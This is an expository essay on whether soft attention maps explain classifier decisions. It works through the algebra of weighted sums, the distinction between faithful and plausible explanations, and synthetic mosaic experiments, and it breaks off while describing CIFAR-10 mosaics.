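# Soft Attention over Input Regions as an Explanation of Classifier Decisions, Compared with Its Use in Reinforcement Learning

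## How soft attention over regions works and what it would have to show to explain a decision

Soft attention is a neural network component that gives each part of an input a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted sum of the parts' features to the rest of the network. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it for English-to-French translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, and designers later added it to image captioners, image classifiers and game-playing agents. In an image, the parts, or regions, are the cells of a coarse grid or patches cut from the picture. In a sentence, each region is a single word position.

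The network computes these weights while producing its output, so anyone with access to the network can draw them over the input as a heatmap, called an attention map. Bahdanau and his co-authors drew such maps for pairs of sentences and took them to show which source words mattered more for each translated word. People read attention maps for image classifiers in much the same way. If the map is bright over a dog and the label is "dog", the viewer concludes that the classifier chose the label because of the dog. Researchers disagree about whether that conclusion follows. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the large literature set off by a 2019 dispute over text classifiers.

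### From a photograph to a label

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as "dog", "wolf" or "cat". Its designers train it by supervised learning, which means they supply correctly labelled photographs and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters until the right label usually gets the highest probability.

An encoder, typically a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the picture), turns the photograph into a grid of $L$ cells. Each cell $i$ gets a feature vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers describing what the picture contains around that spot. A scoring function $f$, itself a small neural network, then rates every cell:

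$$e_i = f(\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The ratings can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\exp(e_k)}$$

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the feature vectors,

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{v}_i ,$$

and a classification network $g$ maps $\mathbf{z}$ to one score per class, which another softmax turns into probabilities. Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of region $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$, as the thing the weight multiplies, is the region's value vector. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, study this bare arrangement, with $f$ as the "focus" model and $g$ as the "classification" model. Larger systems elaborate on it.

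Suppose the image has only four regions, with ratings 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A region rated one point higher than another always gets about 2.72 times its weight, and adding the same constant to all four ratings doesn't change the weights. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so they sum to one for a photograph of an empty beach just as they do for a photograph of a dog. No region ever gets a weight of exactly zero.

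In this example, each value vector holds two numbers, one that rises with fur and one that rises with sky. The vectors for the four regions, in order, are (3, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 4), and their weighted sum is about (2.02, 0.69). The classification network receives only those two sums, so it cannot recover which regions supplied the 0.69 of sky. Real encoders produce far more features, most of which have no convenient name.

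The layer fixes the weights before $g$ computes any class score, so this plain design produces one map per photograph, and the scores for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" all depend on that same map. The model learns the weights without being given correct values for them. Every step above is differentiable, so the error in the final label passes back through the weighted sum and adjusts the scoring function, along with the rest of the model, to reduce it. Pandey and his co-authors describe the ideal map as one with a weight of 1 on the region that determines the label and 0 everywhere else. But they point out that because the training data don't identify that region, one can reasonably expect only accuracy from a well-trained model. Experiments are needed to find out whether its map is also sensible.

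### Hard attention and self-attention

Two relatives of soft attention share its vocabulary, and results about them do not transfer automatically.

Hard attention selects one region and discards the others. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built soft and hard versions of an image captioner in *Show, Attend and Tell*. The hard version uses the attention weights as probabilities to draw one region at random at each step, and passes on only that region's feature vector. The other regions contribute nothing through the attention layer at that step, so it is clearer where the information came from. The hard version is more difficult to train because a random draw has no gradient. Xu and his co-authors trained it with a sampling method equivalent to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that makes choices more likely if they led to good results. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) applied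 hard attention to handwritten digits. Its network took a series of small crops and received a reward of 1 if its final label was right and 0 otherwise. With six crops, it matched a fully connected network that received the whole centred digit.

The weighted sum in soft attention equals the average of the vectors that hard attention would pass on over many draws. It is smooth and easy to train, but it blends every region into the result. The two versions differ little in accuracy. On COCO, the largest of the captioning datasets that Xu and his co-authors used, the soft version scored 70.7 and the hard version 71.8 on BLEU-1, which measures the words that a generated caption shares with human ones.

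Self-attention is the mechanism inside transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed. Each position in the input produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, and computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax and the weighted sum are the same as before. What differs is that the layer returns a new vector for every position instead of one vector for the whole input, and the network then repeats the operation. The original encoder has six layers with eight parallel attention heads in each, hence 48 tables of weights for a single input, and for 196 regions each table would have 196 rows and 196 columns. From the second layer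 on, the vector at a given position is already a mixture of vectors from other positions. Residual connections also add each layer's input to its output, so information travels around the attention step as well as through it. Vaswani and his co-authors did suggest greater interpretability as a side benefit. Still, a reader who wants "the" attention map of such a network has first to decide how to get one map out of 48 tables. A layer that pools the regions once, just before the classifier, gives the heatmap reading a much better chance.

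### Captions and bags of patches

The captioner of Xu and his co-authors did much to popularise the heatmap. Captioning is supervised learning too: the training data are images with human-written captions, and each word of the output is a choice among 10,000 vocabulary items. The encoder is a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs, and its output is a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 512 features each, so there are 196 value vectors. A recurrent network, which carries a state vector $\mathbf{h}$ from one step to the next, then produces the caption word by word. The scoring function takes this state into account,

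$$e_{ti} = f(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{h}_{t-1}),$$

and so there is a fresh map for every word $t$.

To draw the attention map, Xu and his co-authors enlarged the 14 by 14 grid of weights by a factor of 16 to match the 224 by 224 pixel input, then smoothed it with a Gaussian filter. The soft highlighting that follows the outline of a frisbee or a bird therefore comes partly from this processing. The underlying cells are coarse, and they note that the areas of the image feeding neighbouring cells overlap heavily. Based on example images, they reported that the learned alignments "correspond very strongly with human intuition" and that maps for wrong captions help to show why the mistake occurred.

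Two details of the design make the attention maps harder to interpret. The recurrent network's starting state is computed from the plain average of all 196 vectors, so every region contributes equally to the caption before the first map is computed. The training objective also includes a penalty that pushes each region's total weight, summed over the whole caption, towards one. Xu and his co-authors reported that this penalty improved the captions, but it also means that a region can receive weight at some word partly because it has received too little so far.

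The other standard use comes from a setting where labels are scarce. In multiple instance learning the training data consist of sets of items, called bags, and only the whole bag has a label. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, and negative if none is. The items have labels in principle, but the learner never gets them. A tissue slide is the natural example: a pathologist marks the slide as malignant without outlining the malignant cells, and the slide is far too large to process whole, so software cuts it into patches. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed to merge the patches by soft attention. This is attention pooling, and its scoring function is a small two-layer network,

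$$e_k = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(W\mathbf{v}_k),$$

with a learned vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a learned matrix $W$. A "gated" variant multiplies the tanh term, element by element, by a second learned term between 0 and 1, because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and may be too simple on its own. There is no recurrent state, the order of the patches makes no difference, and each bag gets one map.

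Ilse and his co-authors hoped that in a positive bag the high weights would fall on the key instances, the items that make the bag positive. They first tested this on bags of handwritten digits, which were positive whenever they contained a 9, and showed an example of 13 digits in which every 9 got a high weight. They then used 58 breast tissue images, each cut into 672 patches, and 100 colon tissue images in which individual cell nuclei are labeled. They defined a colon bag as positive if it contained epithelial nuclei, the type from which colon cancer originates. Judging by eye on example images, they found a substantial match between the heatmap and the true positions of those nuclei. They described the weights as a proxy for patch scores, because the attention network does not classify individual patches.

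On the colon images, attention pooling reached an accuracy of 0.904, against 0.860 for an otherwise similar network that gave all patches equal weight. On the breast images, attention pooling reached 0.745 and the equal-weight network 0.741, a difference well within the margin of error, while the gated variant of attention reached 0.755. If a separately trained network does about as well with equal weights, accuracy on that task gives little reason to think that the learned weights single out anything essential.

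The heatmap would look decisive even if the attention weights were nearly equal. Ilse and his co-authors rescaled the weights before drawing it, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. With 672 patches, the average weight is about 0.0015. If all the weights in a bag lay between 0.0014 and 0.0016, the map would still run from black to full brightness, as it would if one patch held nearly all the weight. A negative bag would also produce a map with this full range, although it has no key instances.

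### Learning from reward instead of labels

Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with a reward. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, receives an observation and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, such as points scored, and another observation that depends partly on that action. In the standard formulation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the goal is to choose a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. The policy is the rule that turns observations into action probabilities. Many agents also compute a value estimate, which predicts the total future reward from the present state, usually counting later rewards for less. (Value estimates are unrelated to value vectors.) The agent has no label for the right action at each step, and a good result may come many steps after the action that caused it. The attention layer can stay the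 same as in a classifier. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) places the same softmax and weighted sum in an agent for Atari games, where the result feeds both a policy and a value estimate.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can fail in either way, and much of the confusion about attention maps comes from treating the two as the same. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses both terms and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach their goal.

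Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations can be plausible and useful without being faithful. The system labels texts and explains each label with a heatmap over the words. The heatmap highlights random content words when the label is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the heatmap than without it, because a plausible heatmap indicates a correct label. But the explanation is not faithful at all, because the highlighted words have no connection with how the system reached its label.

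Suppose that most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, and that the classifier has learned to rely on the grass. A faithful map would highlight the grass, and most people would think it was broken. A map that highlighted the dog would look right but hide the classifier's reliance on grass, which an explanation is supposed to expose. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning.

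Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against testing explanations against human-provided correct answers, since these tests measure what the model should have used. The agreement with intuition in the captioning work is thus evidence only of plausibility. The colon images offer somewhat better evidence, because the epithelial nuclei determine the label by construction and an accurate classifier has to get information about them from somewhere. A match between the attention map and the nuclei is then at least suggestive, though the network may get some of that information from patches with low weights.

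Attention weights are part of the model's computation, whereas a saliency map is computed after training from gradients or from changes to the input. Defenders of attention maps can point to this difference, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim to be "inherently interpretable" must pass the same tests as explanations produced after the fact. They also think that nobody will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, because any explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. That seems the right standard here, and it means that a single counterexample is not enough to reject attention maps as explanations.

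### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that an attention map explains a decision can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. In a photograph labelled "dog", for example, the attention weights might be 0.64 for the dog's head, 0.24 for its collar, 0.09 for the lawn and 0.03 for the sky.

The weakest version is a claim about location, that the map shows where the model read its information. In this case, it would mean that the head supplied most of what reached the classifier and the sky hardly anything. This is true of the value vectors almost by definition, because the layer multiplies each one by its weight before adding them up. It is less obviously true of the picture, because a value vector for the head may also carry information about the collar or the lawn. Bahdanau and his co-authors say that each word's vector in their translation model contains information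 about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the neighbouring words. The location claim also requires the attention layer to be the only route from the image to the output, but the captioner has a second route through its starting state.

A stronger claim is that regions with larger weights have a larger effect on the output. A removal test can check this by deleting, blurring or replacing regions in order of their weight and measuring how the output changes. Removing the head should lower the probability of "dog" more than removing the collar does, and removing the sky should leave it almost unchanged. Such tests usually assume that regions contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg list as an assumption without endorsing it. If the photograph contains two similar dogs, removing either one may change the probability very little, although the label depends on there being at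 least one.

The strongest version of the claim is that the map shows why the output was "dog" and not "wolf". The judge in the recidivism example needs this kind of explanation, and most viewers take it from a heatmap without noticing. It requires a contrast between classes. A bright patch on the animal's head is compatible with "dog" because the ears are floppy, but it would be equally compatible with "wolf" if they were pointed. Even a perfect removal test would not be enough if it showed only that the probability of "dog" collapses without the head, because the probability of "wolf" might collapse too. To support the claim, the map, or something read together with it, would have to separate what favoured "dog" over "wolf" from what showed only that the picture contained an animal.

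## What the mathematics allows attention weights to mean

We can work out part of what attention weights mean using algebra, without training a model. Much depends on the classification network $g$ that follows the weighted sum. Attention maps are most likely to explain the classifier's decisions when $g$ is a single linear layer, the simplest choice.

### A linear classifier after the weighted sum

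A linear classifier learns a bias $b_c$ and a class vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ for each class $c$. The class vector holds one number per feature. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each entry of the class vector by the matching entry of the weighted sum $\mathbf{z}$, adds up the results (this is the dot product) and adds the bias. Since $\mathbf{z}$ is itself a sum over regions, the score splits exactly into one term per region:

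$$s_c = b_c + \mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{z} = b_c + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_i\,(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The contribution of region $i$ is therefore $\alpha_i(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$, the product of its attention weight and a term that measures how strongly its features favour class $c$. This second term can be negative.

Real models have this form. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) worked with the recurrent text classifiers at the centre of the 2019 dispute, in which a linear classifier follows the attention layer. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) wrote out the same sum for tissue slides with 512 features per patch.

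Suppose that the bias is zero and that, in the earlier photograph, the dot products of the head, collar, lawn and sky with the class vector for "dog" are −0.5, 2, 1 and 5, respectively. The head might have a negative value because the ears are pointed.

| Region | Weight | Dot product for "dog" | Contribution | Score without the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.64 | −0.5 | −0.32 | 2.00 |
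| Collar | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 | −0.11 |
| Lawn | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Sky | 0.03 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The contributions add up to a score of 0.40. The head, by far the brightest region on the attention map, lowers the score for "dog". The sky contributes more than the lawn, although its weight is only a third of the lawn's. The last column gives the score after removing one region and rescaling the remaining weights proportionally to sum to one. Without the head, the other three regions have weights of about 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, and the score rises to about 2.0.

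The head's contribution was −0.32, yet its removal raised the score by 1.6. The two numbers differ because removal also hands the region's share of the weight to the others. With a zero bias, removing region $j$ changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,\bigl(s_c-\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_j\bigr),$$

so the score goes up whenever the region's dot product is below the current weighted average. A region with a dot product of 0.2 in a photograph that scores 0.40 makes a positive contribution, and the score would still rise without it. Anyone who runs a removal test on such a model has to decide which of the two quantities the test is about.

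For a given class, the regions' contributions are strictly proportional to their attention weights only if all the dot products are equal. In that case the weights don't affect the score, because they sum to one. When the dot products differ, the weights can still rank the regions correctly if the dot products are all positive and don't vary much, but whether this is so can't be determined from the weights alone.

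### One map for every class

The strongest reading of an attention map requires a contrast between classes, which is also exact in the linear case. Suppose that the dot products with the class vector for "wolf" are 0.5, −1, 1 and 5. The score for "wolf" is then 0.32, and subtracting it region by region from the score for "dog" gives −0.64 for the head, 0.72 for the collar and zero for both the lawn and the sky. The label is "dog", by a margin of 0.08, because of the collar. The sky added 0.15 to both scores, so it did not affect the choice.

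The attention map is identical in both calculations. The answer to "why dog and not wolf?" lies instead in products that differ for each pair of classes.

*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) gives a less artificial example from pathology, a model that sorts tissue slides into benign, suspicious and malignant. Some normal tissue closely resembles cancer, and a good model may need it as evidence against malignancy. That tissue can then receive a high weight and look exactly as a tumour would on the attention map. A patch may also be bright because it favours "suspicious" or any other class. A pathologist who takes the bright spots for suspected cancer would misread the map even if the model were working perfectly.

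### Comparison with gradients and LIME

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the output of two kinds of saliency map for a model close to this favourable case. Their model is a text classifier with a single attention layer, several parallel heads and a linear layer on top. It labels a document positive if the linear layer's score is above zero.

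The first kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a word's input vector changes slightly. For a model with one head, their formula for word $t$ comes to

$$\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}\mathbf{w}+\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_t-\mathbf{z})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^{\top}\mathbf{q}\right],$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys and $\mathbf{q}$ is the query. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value vector, and the second is the effect of changing the attention weights. The second contains the same comparison between one region's dot product and the weighted average that governed removal above. Both terms carry the factor $\alpha_t$, which Lopardo and his co-authors offer as a partial explanation of why gradients and attention weights correlate. A correlation of that kind is partly built into the formula, so it is weak support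 for the attention map.

The other method is LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. For long documents and many samples, the coefficient of word $t$ in a one-head model is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\alpha_t\mathbf{v}_t-\alpha'_t\mathbf{v}'_t\right),$$

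where the primes mark the weight and value vector that the placeholder would have in the same position. Apart from a constant factor, LIME thus estimates the region's contribution minus the contribution of whatever replaced it. If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_t$ is zero, the word's attention weight drops out of the estimate however large it is.

Lopardo and his co-authors conclude that the after-the-fact methods give more useful insight than the attention weights. Their formulas support this for the sign of a word's influence. In their sentiment analysis example, all the methods picked out the word "questionable", but only LIME and a variant of the gradient method marked it as negative. For a model this simple, though, one could read the product of weight and dot product directly from the network, without sampling. The proof for LIME also assumes that no word occurs twice, although the formula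 matched LIME's output well on documents with repeated words. The model has no further non-linear layers, and Lopardo and his co-authors warn that the results may not carry over to deeper networks.

### Information from neighbouring regions

In most networks, the sky's value vector also contains information about other parts of the input, because the encoder combines information from several parts before the attention layer applies its weights. The discussion so far has assumed that this vector represents only the sky.

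In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT, a 12-layer transformer for text, mixes information from different words at each position. For 408 text samples, they calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to each input word, and converted the sensitivities into shares that sum to 100%. The median share of the word originally at the position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. So when a heatmap colours a word by the attention weight on its position in the upper layers, that weight applies to a vector that blends information from many words.

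The position keeps some connection with its original word. In the last two layers, that word was the largest contributor at about 70% of positions. Applying a learned linear transformation and then finding the closest input word recovered the right word for 93% of the vectors in the final layer. Most of the mixing came from close neighbours. The contributions were estimated from gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes, so they are a rough guide to how much information about each word is present.

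The recurrent text classifiers have the same problem even with a single attention layer, because their encoder reads the sentence in both directions. Tutek and Šnajder add that a sentiment label gives the network no incentive to keep information about a particular word beyond what the task needs. They propose appending the word's original vector to its encoded one, or penalizing the distance between the two during training, so that a weight on a position would be closer to a weight on its word.

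For images, the amount of mixing depends on the encoder. Neighbouring cells of a convolutional network cover overlapping parts of the image, as in the captioner. A model for tissue slides can avoid mixing if its encoder processes each patch separately and the patches don't overlap, as in the model of Sun and colleagues. Each patch's vector then describes only that patch. Self-attention between the patches before pooling would bring the mixing back.

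### Classifiers with further layers

Many classifiers place one or more hidden layers between the weighted sum and the class scores, so a score no longer splits exactly into contributions from each region. Suppose that the score for "malignant" is zero until the evidence for a tumour in $\mathbf{z}$ exceeds 0.5, and then equals the excess. Two patches that each supply 0.4 produce a score of 0.3 together, but neither produces any score alone. Deleting either patch without changing the other's contribution therefore removes the entire 0.3, and the two effects sum to 0.6, twice the actual score.

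Dividing the 0.3 is still possible, but it requires a convention. The best-known is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each patch's effect over all the orders in which the patches could be added. Here it gives each patch 0.15. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that attention weights cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Part of the mismatch is that Shapley values can be negative and must add up to the quantity they divide, whereas attention weights are positive and add up to one for every input.

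Near a particular input, a smooth classifier behaves almost linearly, and the gradient of the score with respect to $\mathbf{z}$ can replace the class vector. This approximation predicts the effect of small changes, but it may fail badly when a whole region is removed, as it would in the threshold example.

Sun and colleagues attribute the influence of patches with low attention to these non-linear layers. But even with a purely linear classifier, the sky in the table had more influence than one would expect from its attention weight. A linear last layer makes an exact split possible, but the attention map does not show that split.

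### Different weights with the same weighted sum

Different attention maps can also produce exactly the same weighted sum. In the earlier example with one feature for fur and one for sky, the value vectors were (3, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 4). The four weights in the table give the sums 2.01 and 0.69, and so do weights of 0.56, 0.04, 0.33 and 0.07. The second region goes from second brightest to darkest in the map, but any classifier placed after the attention layer would receive the same input and return the same output.

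Different attention weights can give the same weighted sum whenever there are more weights than conditions on them. A change to the weights must leave each of the $d$ features of the weighted sum unchanged and keep the weights summing to one. These are $d+1$ conditions on $L$ weights, so at least $L-d-1$ independent changes satisfy them all. In the small example that is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and for a slide with 10,000 patches and 512 features per patch it is at least 9,487. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. For a photograph with 196 regions and 512 features, there are more conditions than weights, and in general no nonzero change satisfies them.

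The attention weights for the photograph are less tightly determined than this count suggests, because the count concerns the weighted sum and not the class scores. With a linear classifier and three classes, keeping the scores fixed places three conditions on any change to the weights, and keeping the total weight fixed adds a fourth. This leaves at least 192 independent changes that preserve all three scores. The weights are even less certain when neighbouring cells have similar features, because moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the sum.

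Brunner and colleagues proved the result for self-attention, where the count applies to each head separately. A head in BERT has value vectors of length 64, so its weights can change without affecting its output once a text is slightly longer than 64 tokens. They proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the component of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. On Wikipedia text, the raw and effective weights were identical for short sequences and correlated less as the length grew towards 128 tokens. Some well-known peaks in BERT's attention, on the token that separates two passages, vanished in the effective weights. However, effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to one.

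Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to fix this problem with "efficient attention", a projection that preserves the output and keeps the weights summing to one. The projected weights can be negative, although the paper claims to prove otherwise. For example, if three positions have single-feature values of 1, −1 and 0 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection changes the weights to about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33. The third position now has a third of the total weight, even though its value is zero and it adds nothing to the output.

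Researchers disagree about how much non-uniqueness undermines attention maps as explanations. Naim and Asher argue that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should have led to a different prediction. Non-uniqueness means that this fails for changes to the weights that cancel out. They allow that this may be harmless in some tasks, since a film review can contain several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough to classify it as positive. Tutek and Šnajder quote Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, "Existence does not entail exclusivity", which means that a second set of weights that would also work does not make the first set false. This seems right, because the model used one particular set to compute its output, whether or not others would have worked.

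*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) gives a further reason for caution about the counting argument. It points out that Brunner et al. ignored how the network generates the weights, and finds that the length of the key vectors also limits which alternatives are possible. Attention pooling has a similar limit. The scoring function gives two patches with identical features identical weights, so it cannot produce a map that weights them differently. This leaves a weaker conclusion about training. A pooling model's loss depends on the weights only through the weighted sum, so a slide's label provides no reason to prefer one map to another with the same sum.

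### Weighting by vector length

The easiest correction is to include the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring each region by the length, or norm, of its weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_i\mathbf{v}_i\rVert$. For transformers, they also apply each head's output matrix before taking the norm. A region with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the sum than a region with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2.

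In BERT, separator tokens and punctuation had large weights, but their vectors tended to be short, so they added little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Kobayashi and his co-authors also trained a German-to-English translation model and used the largest value for each word to align the two languages. In the best layer, using norms instead of weights alone reduced the alignment error from 29.8 to 25.0. People made the reference alignments, so the improvement shows that norms are more plausible but only suggests that they are more faithful.

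The norm of a region's weighted value vector measures the region's contribution to the weighted sum better than the raw attention weight does. But the norm has no sign and is the same for every class. A long value vector at right angles to the class vector adds nothing to the class score, and two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel. In the linear case, the dot product of the weighted value vector and the class vector therefore explains a class score better than the norm does.

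### Models that score each patch

Javed and his co-authors changed the model so that an exact split exists. Instead of classifying the weighted sum, their additive version applies a small network $\psi$ to each weighted vector separately and adds up the resulting class scores:

$$s_c=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\psi_c(\alpha_i\mathbf{v}_i)$$

Each patch then has a score for each class, positive if the patch favours the class and negative if it counts against it. The network $\psi$ can be non-linear, but patches can no longer interact at this stage. A sigmoid compresses each patch score to between 0 and 1 for display. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) uses the same scheme, in which values below 0.5 count against the class.

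The restriction did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On the Camelyon16 slides, where the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.830. This is a difference of about seven slides in a test set of 129, and Javed and his co-authors report no error bars. Accuracy was practically unchanged for lung cancer subtypes, at 0.883 and 0.886, and rose from 0.878 to 0.915 for kidney cancer. A model that weighted all regions equally reached 0.918 on the kidney slides, so learned attention was hardly essential there.

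They then drew both maps from the same additive model and compared them with a pathologist's outlines of the tumours. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a map highlights the tumour and little else, was 0.42 for the patch scores and 0.36 for the attention weights. The patch scores also helped diagnose errors. When the model wrongly called a benign slide malignant, the scores highlighted germinal centres, a normal structure in lymph nodes, while the attention map was no help.

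In Javed and colleagues' formula, each attention weight comes from a softmax over all the patches, so removing one patch changes the weights of the others. The patch scores would be exact marginal contributions, equivalent to Shapley values, as they claim, if the weights stayed fixed. The linear classifier in the table is additive, but removing the head changed its score by 1.6, although the head's contribution was only −0.32. The patch scores show exactly how the classifier's score for this input adds up, but they don't predict how it would change if a patch were removed.

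### The argument that attention is faithful by construction

The attention weights are part of the model's own computation, but so are the dot products in the table. A heatmap of the dot products would show the sky as the brightest region and the head as the darkest, the reverse of the attention map. Both maps would show numbers the model used, but they can't both be the reason for the label, so being part of the computation isn't enough to defend the attention map as an explanation. The map accurately records one step of the decision, and the steps it leaves out can reverse its meaning.

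Bastings and Filippova (2020) make a similar objection in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Attention reflects one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other inputs, while saliency methods generally follow the whole path from the input to the score for a chosen class. For a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction, Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. They acknowledge that some saliency methods give unintuitive results, and that a list of importance scores can hardly explain a deep non-linear model.

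In the linear case, a low weight limits a region's contribution, which can't be larger in size than the weight times the lengths of the region's value vector and the class vector. A weight close to zero is therefore fair evidence that the region's own vector had little effect, as long as the vector isn't unusually long. It is weaker evidence that what the region depicts didn't matter, because the same information may have reached the classifier through a neighbour's vector or by a route around the attention layer. Small weights also add up. If 9,000 of the 10,000 patches on a slide have a weight of 0.00005 each, each may look black on the map, but together they hold 45% of the total weight.

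## Experiments where the relevant region is known in advance

The algebra shows what attention weights could mean, but it takes experiments to measure how often a trained model gives the largest weight to the region that determines the label. Ordinary photographs are a poor test because nobody knows in advance which region that is. Researchers can instead build each input from several regions, exactly one of which determines the label, and put that region in a random position. They train the model on the inputs and labels, but not the position, and then count how often the largest attention weight falls on that region.

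Pandey and colleagues built mosaics of nine regions. For each mosaic, they picked a class at random, drew one foreground region from that class, and drew eight background regions from a common pool regardless of the class. The background therefore carries no information about the label. In their model, a focus network assigns a weight to each region, and a classification network receives the weighted sum. The focus is correct if the foreground region gets the largest weight, which would happen in 11% of mosaics by chance.

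### Correct labels from the wrong region

Pandey and his co-authors first trained each model on 200 mosaics whose regions are points in a plane. They found three ways a model could label every mosaic correctly while focusing on the correct region only about 67 to 70% of the time.

Training can miss a good focus network even when one exists. In an experiment with three classes, where the focus and classification networks were both linear, some linear focus network would have rated every foreground region above the background. Training found one that did so for two classes but rated the third below the background. The weighted sum for the third class was mostly background, but it still fell in a different part of the plane from the sums for the other two, so the classification network could recognise it. The focus was correct for two of the three classes, or 67%. Pandey and his co-authors compare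 this to a heatmap that highlights a patch of blue sky to explain the label "dog".

In other cases the focus network is too simple to pick out the foreground. Suppose each region is a single number: 0 for background, −1 for foreground of class A and 1 for foreground of class B. A linear focus network can't rate both −1 and 1 above 0. If the rating is three times the number, a B region gets a weight of 0.72 and the weighted sum is 0.72. An A region gets a weight of only 0.006, so the sum is about −0.006. A classification network that answers "B" above 0.35 and "A" otherwise is always right, although the region with the most weight in every A mosaic is background. Pandey and his co-authors trained an example with the same structure and three classes, and its focus was again correct about 67% of the time.

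A strong classification network may not need the focus network. In the example with single numbers, nine equal weights give a sum of −0.11 for A and 0.11 for B, so the sign alone gives the label. Pandey and his co-authors trained a model on six classes with a linear focus network and a classification network that had a hidden layer. The classification network learned to separate the sums before the focus network learned to find the foreground. At the end of training, the focus network still favoured background regions for three of the six classes.

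These failures have different implications for faithfulness. In the A mosaic with a weight of 0.006 on the foreground, deleting that region changes the sum from −0.006 to 0, and the label stays "A" because the model outputs "A" whenever nothing resembles B. Its map accurately shows where the weighted sum came from, but a viewer would be wrong to take the brightest background region as the reason for the label, since any other background would have led to the same one. With equal weights, deleting the foreground removes the only evidence for the label, but the flat map doesn't show that the label depends on that region. Counting correct focus compares the map with what determined the label in the data, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about tests of what the model should have used applies here too, although an accurate model can't ignore the foreground altogether.

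### Mosaics of photographs and sparse attention

Pandey and his co-authors then made mosaics from CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The foreground was a car, a plane or a bird, and the background came from the other seven classes. They trained on 30,000 mosaics and tested on 10,000. Both networks were convolutional. In the basic version, the weighted sum blended the nine pictures pixel by pixel.

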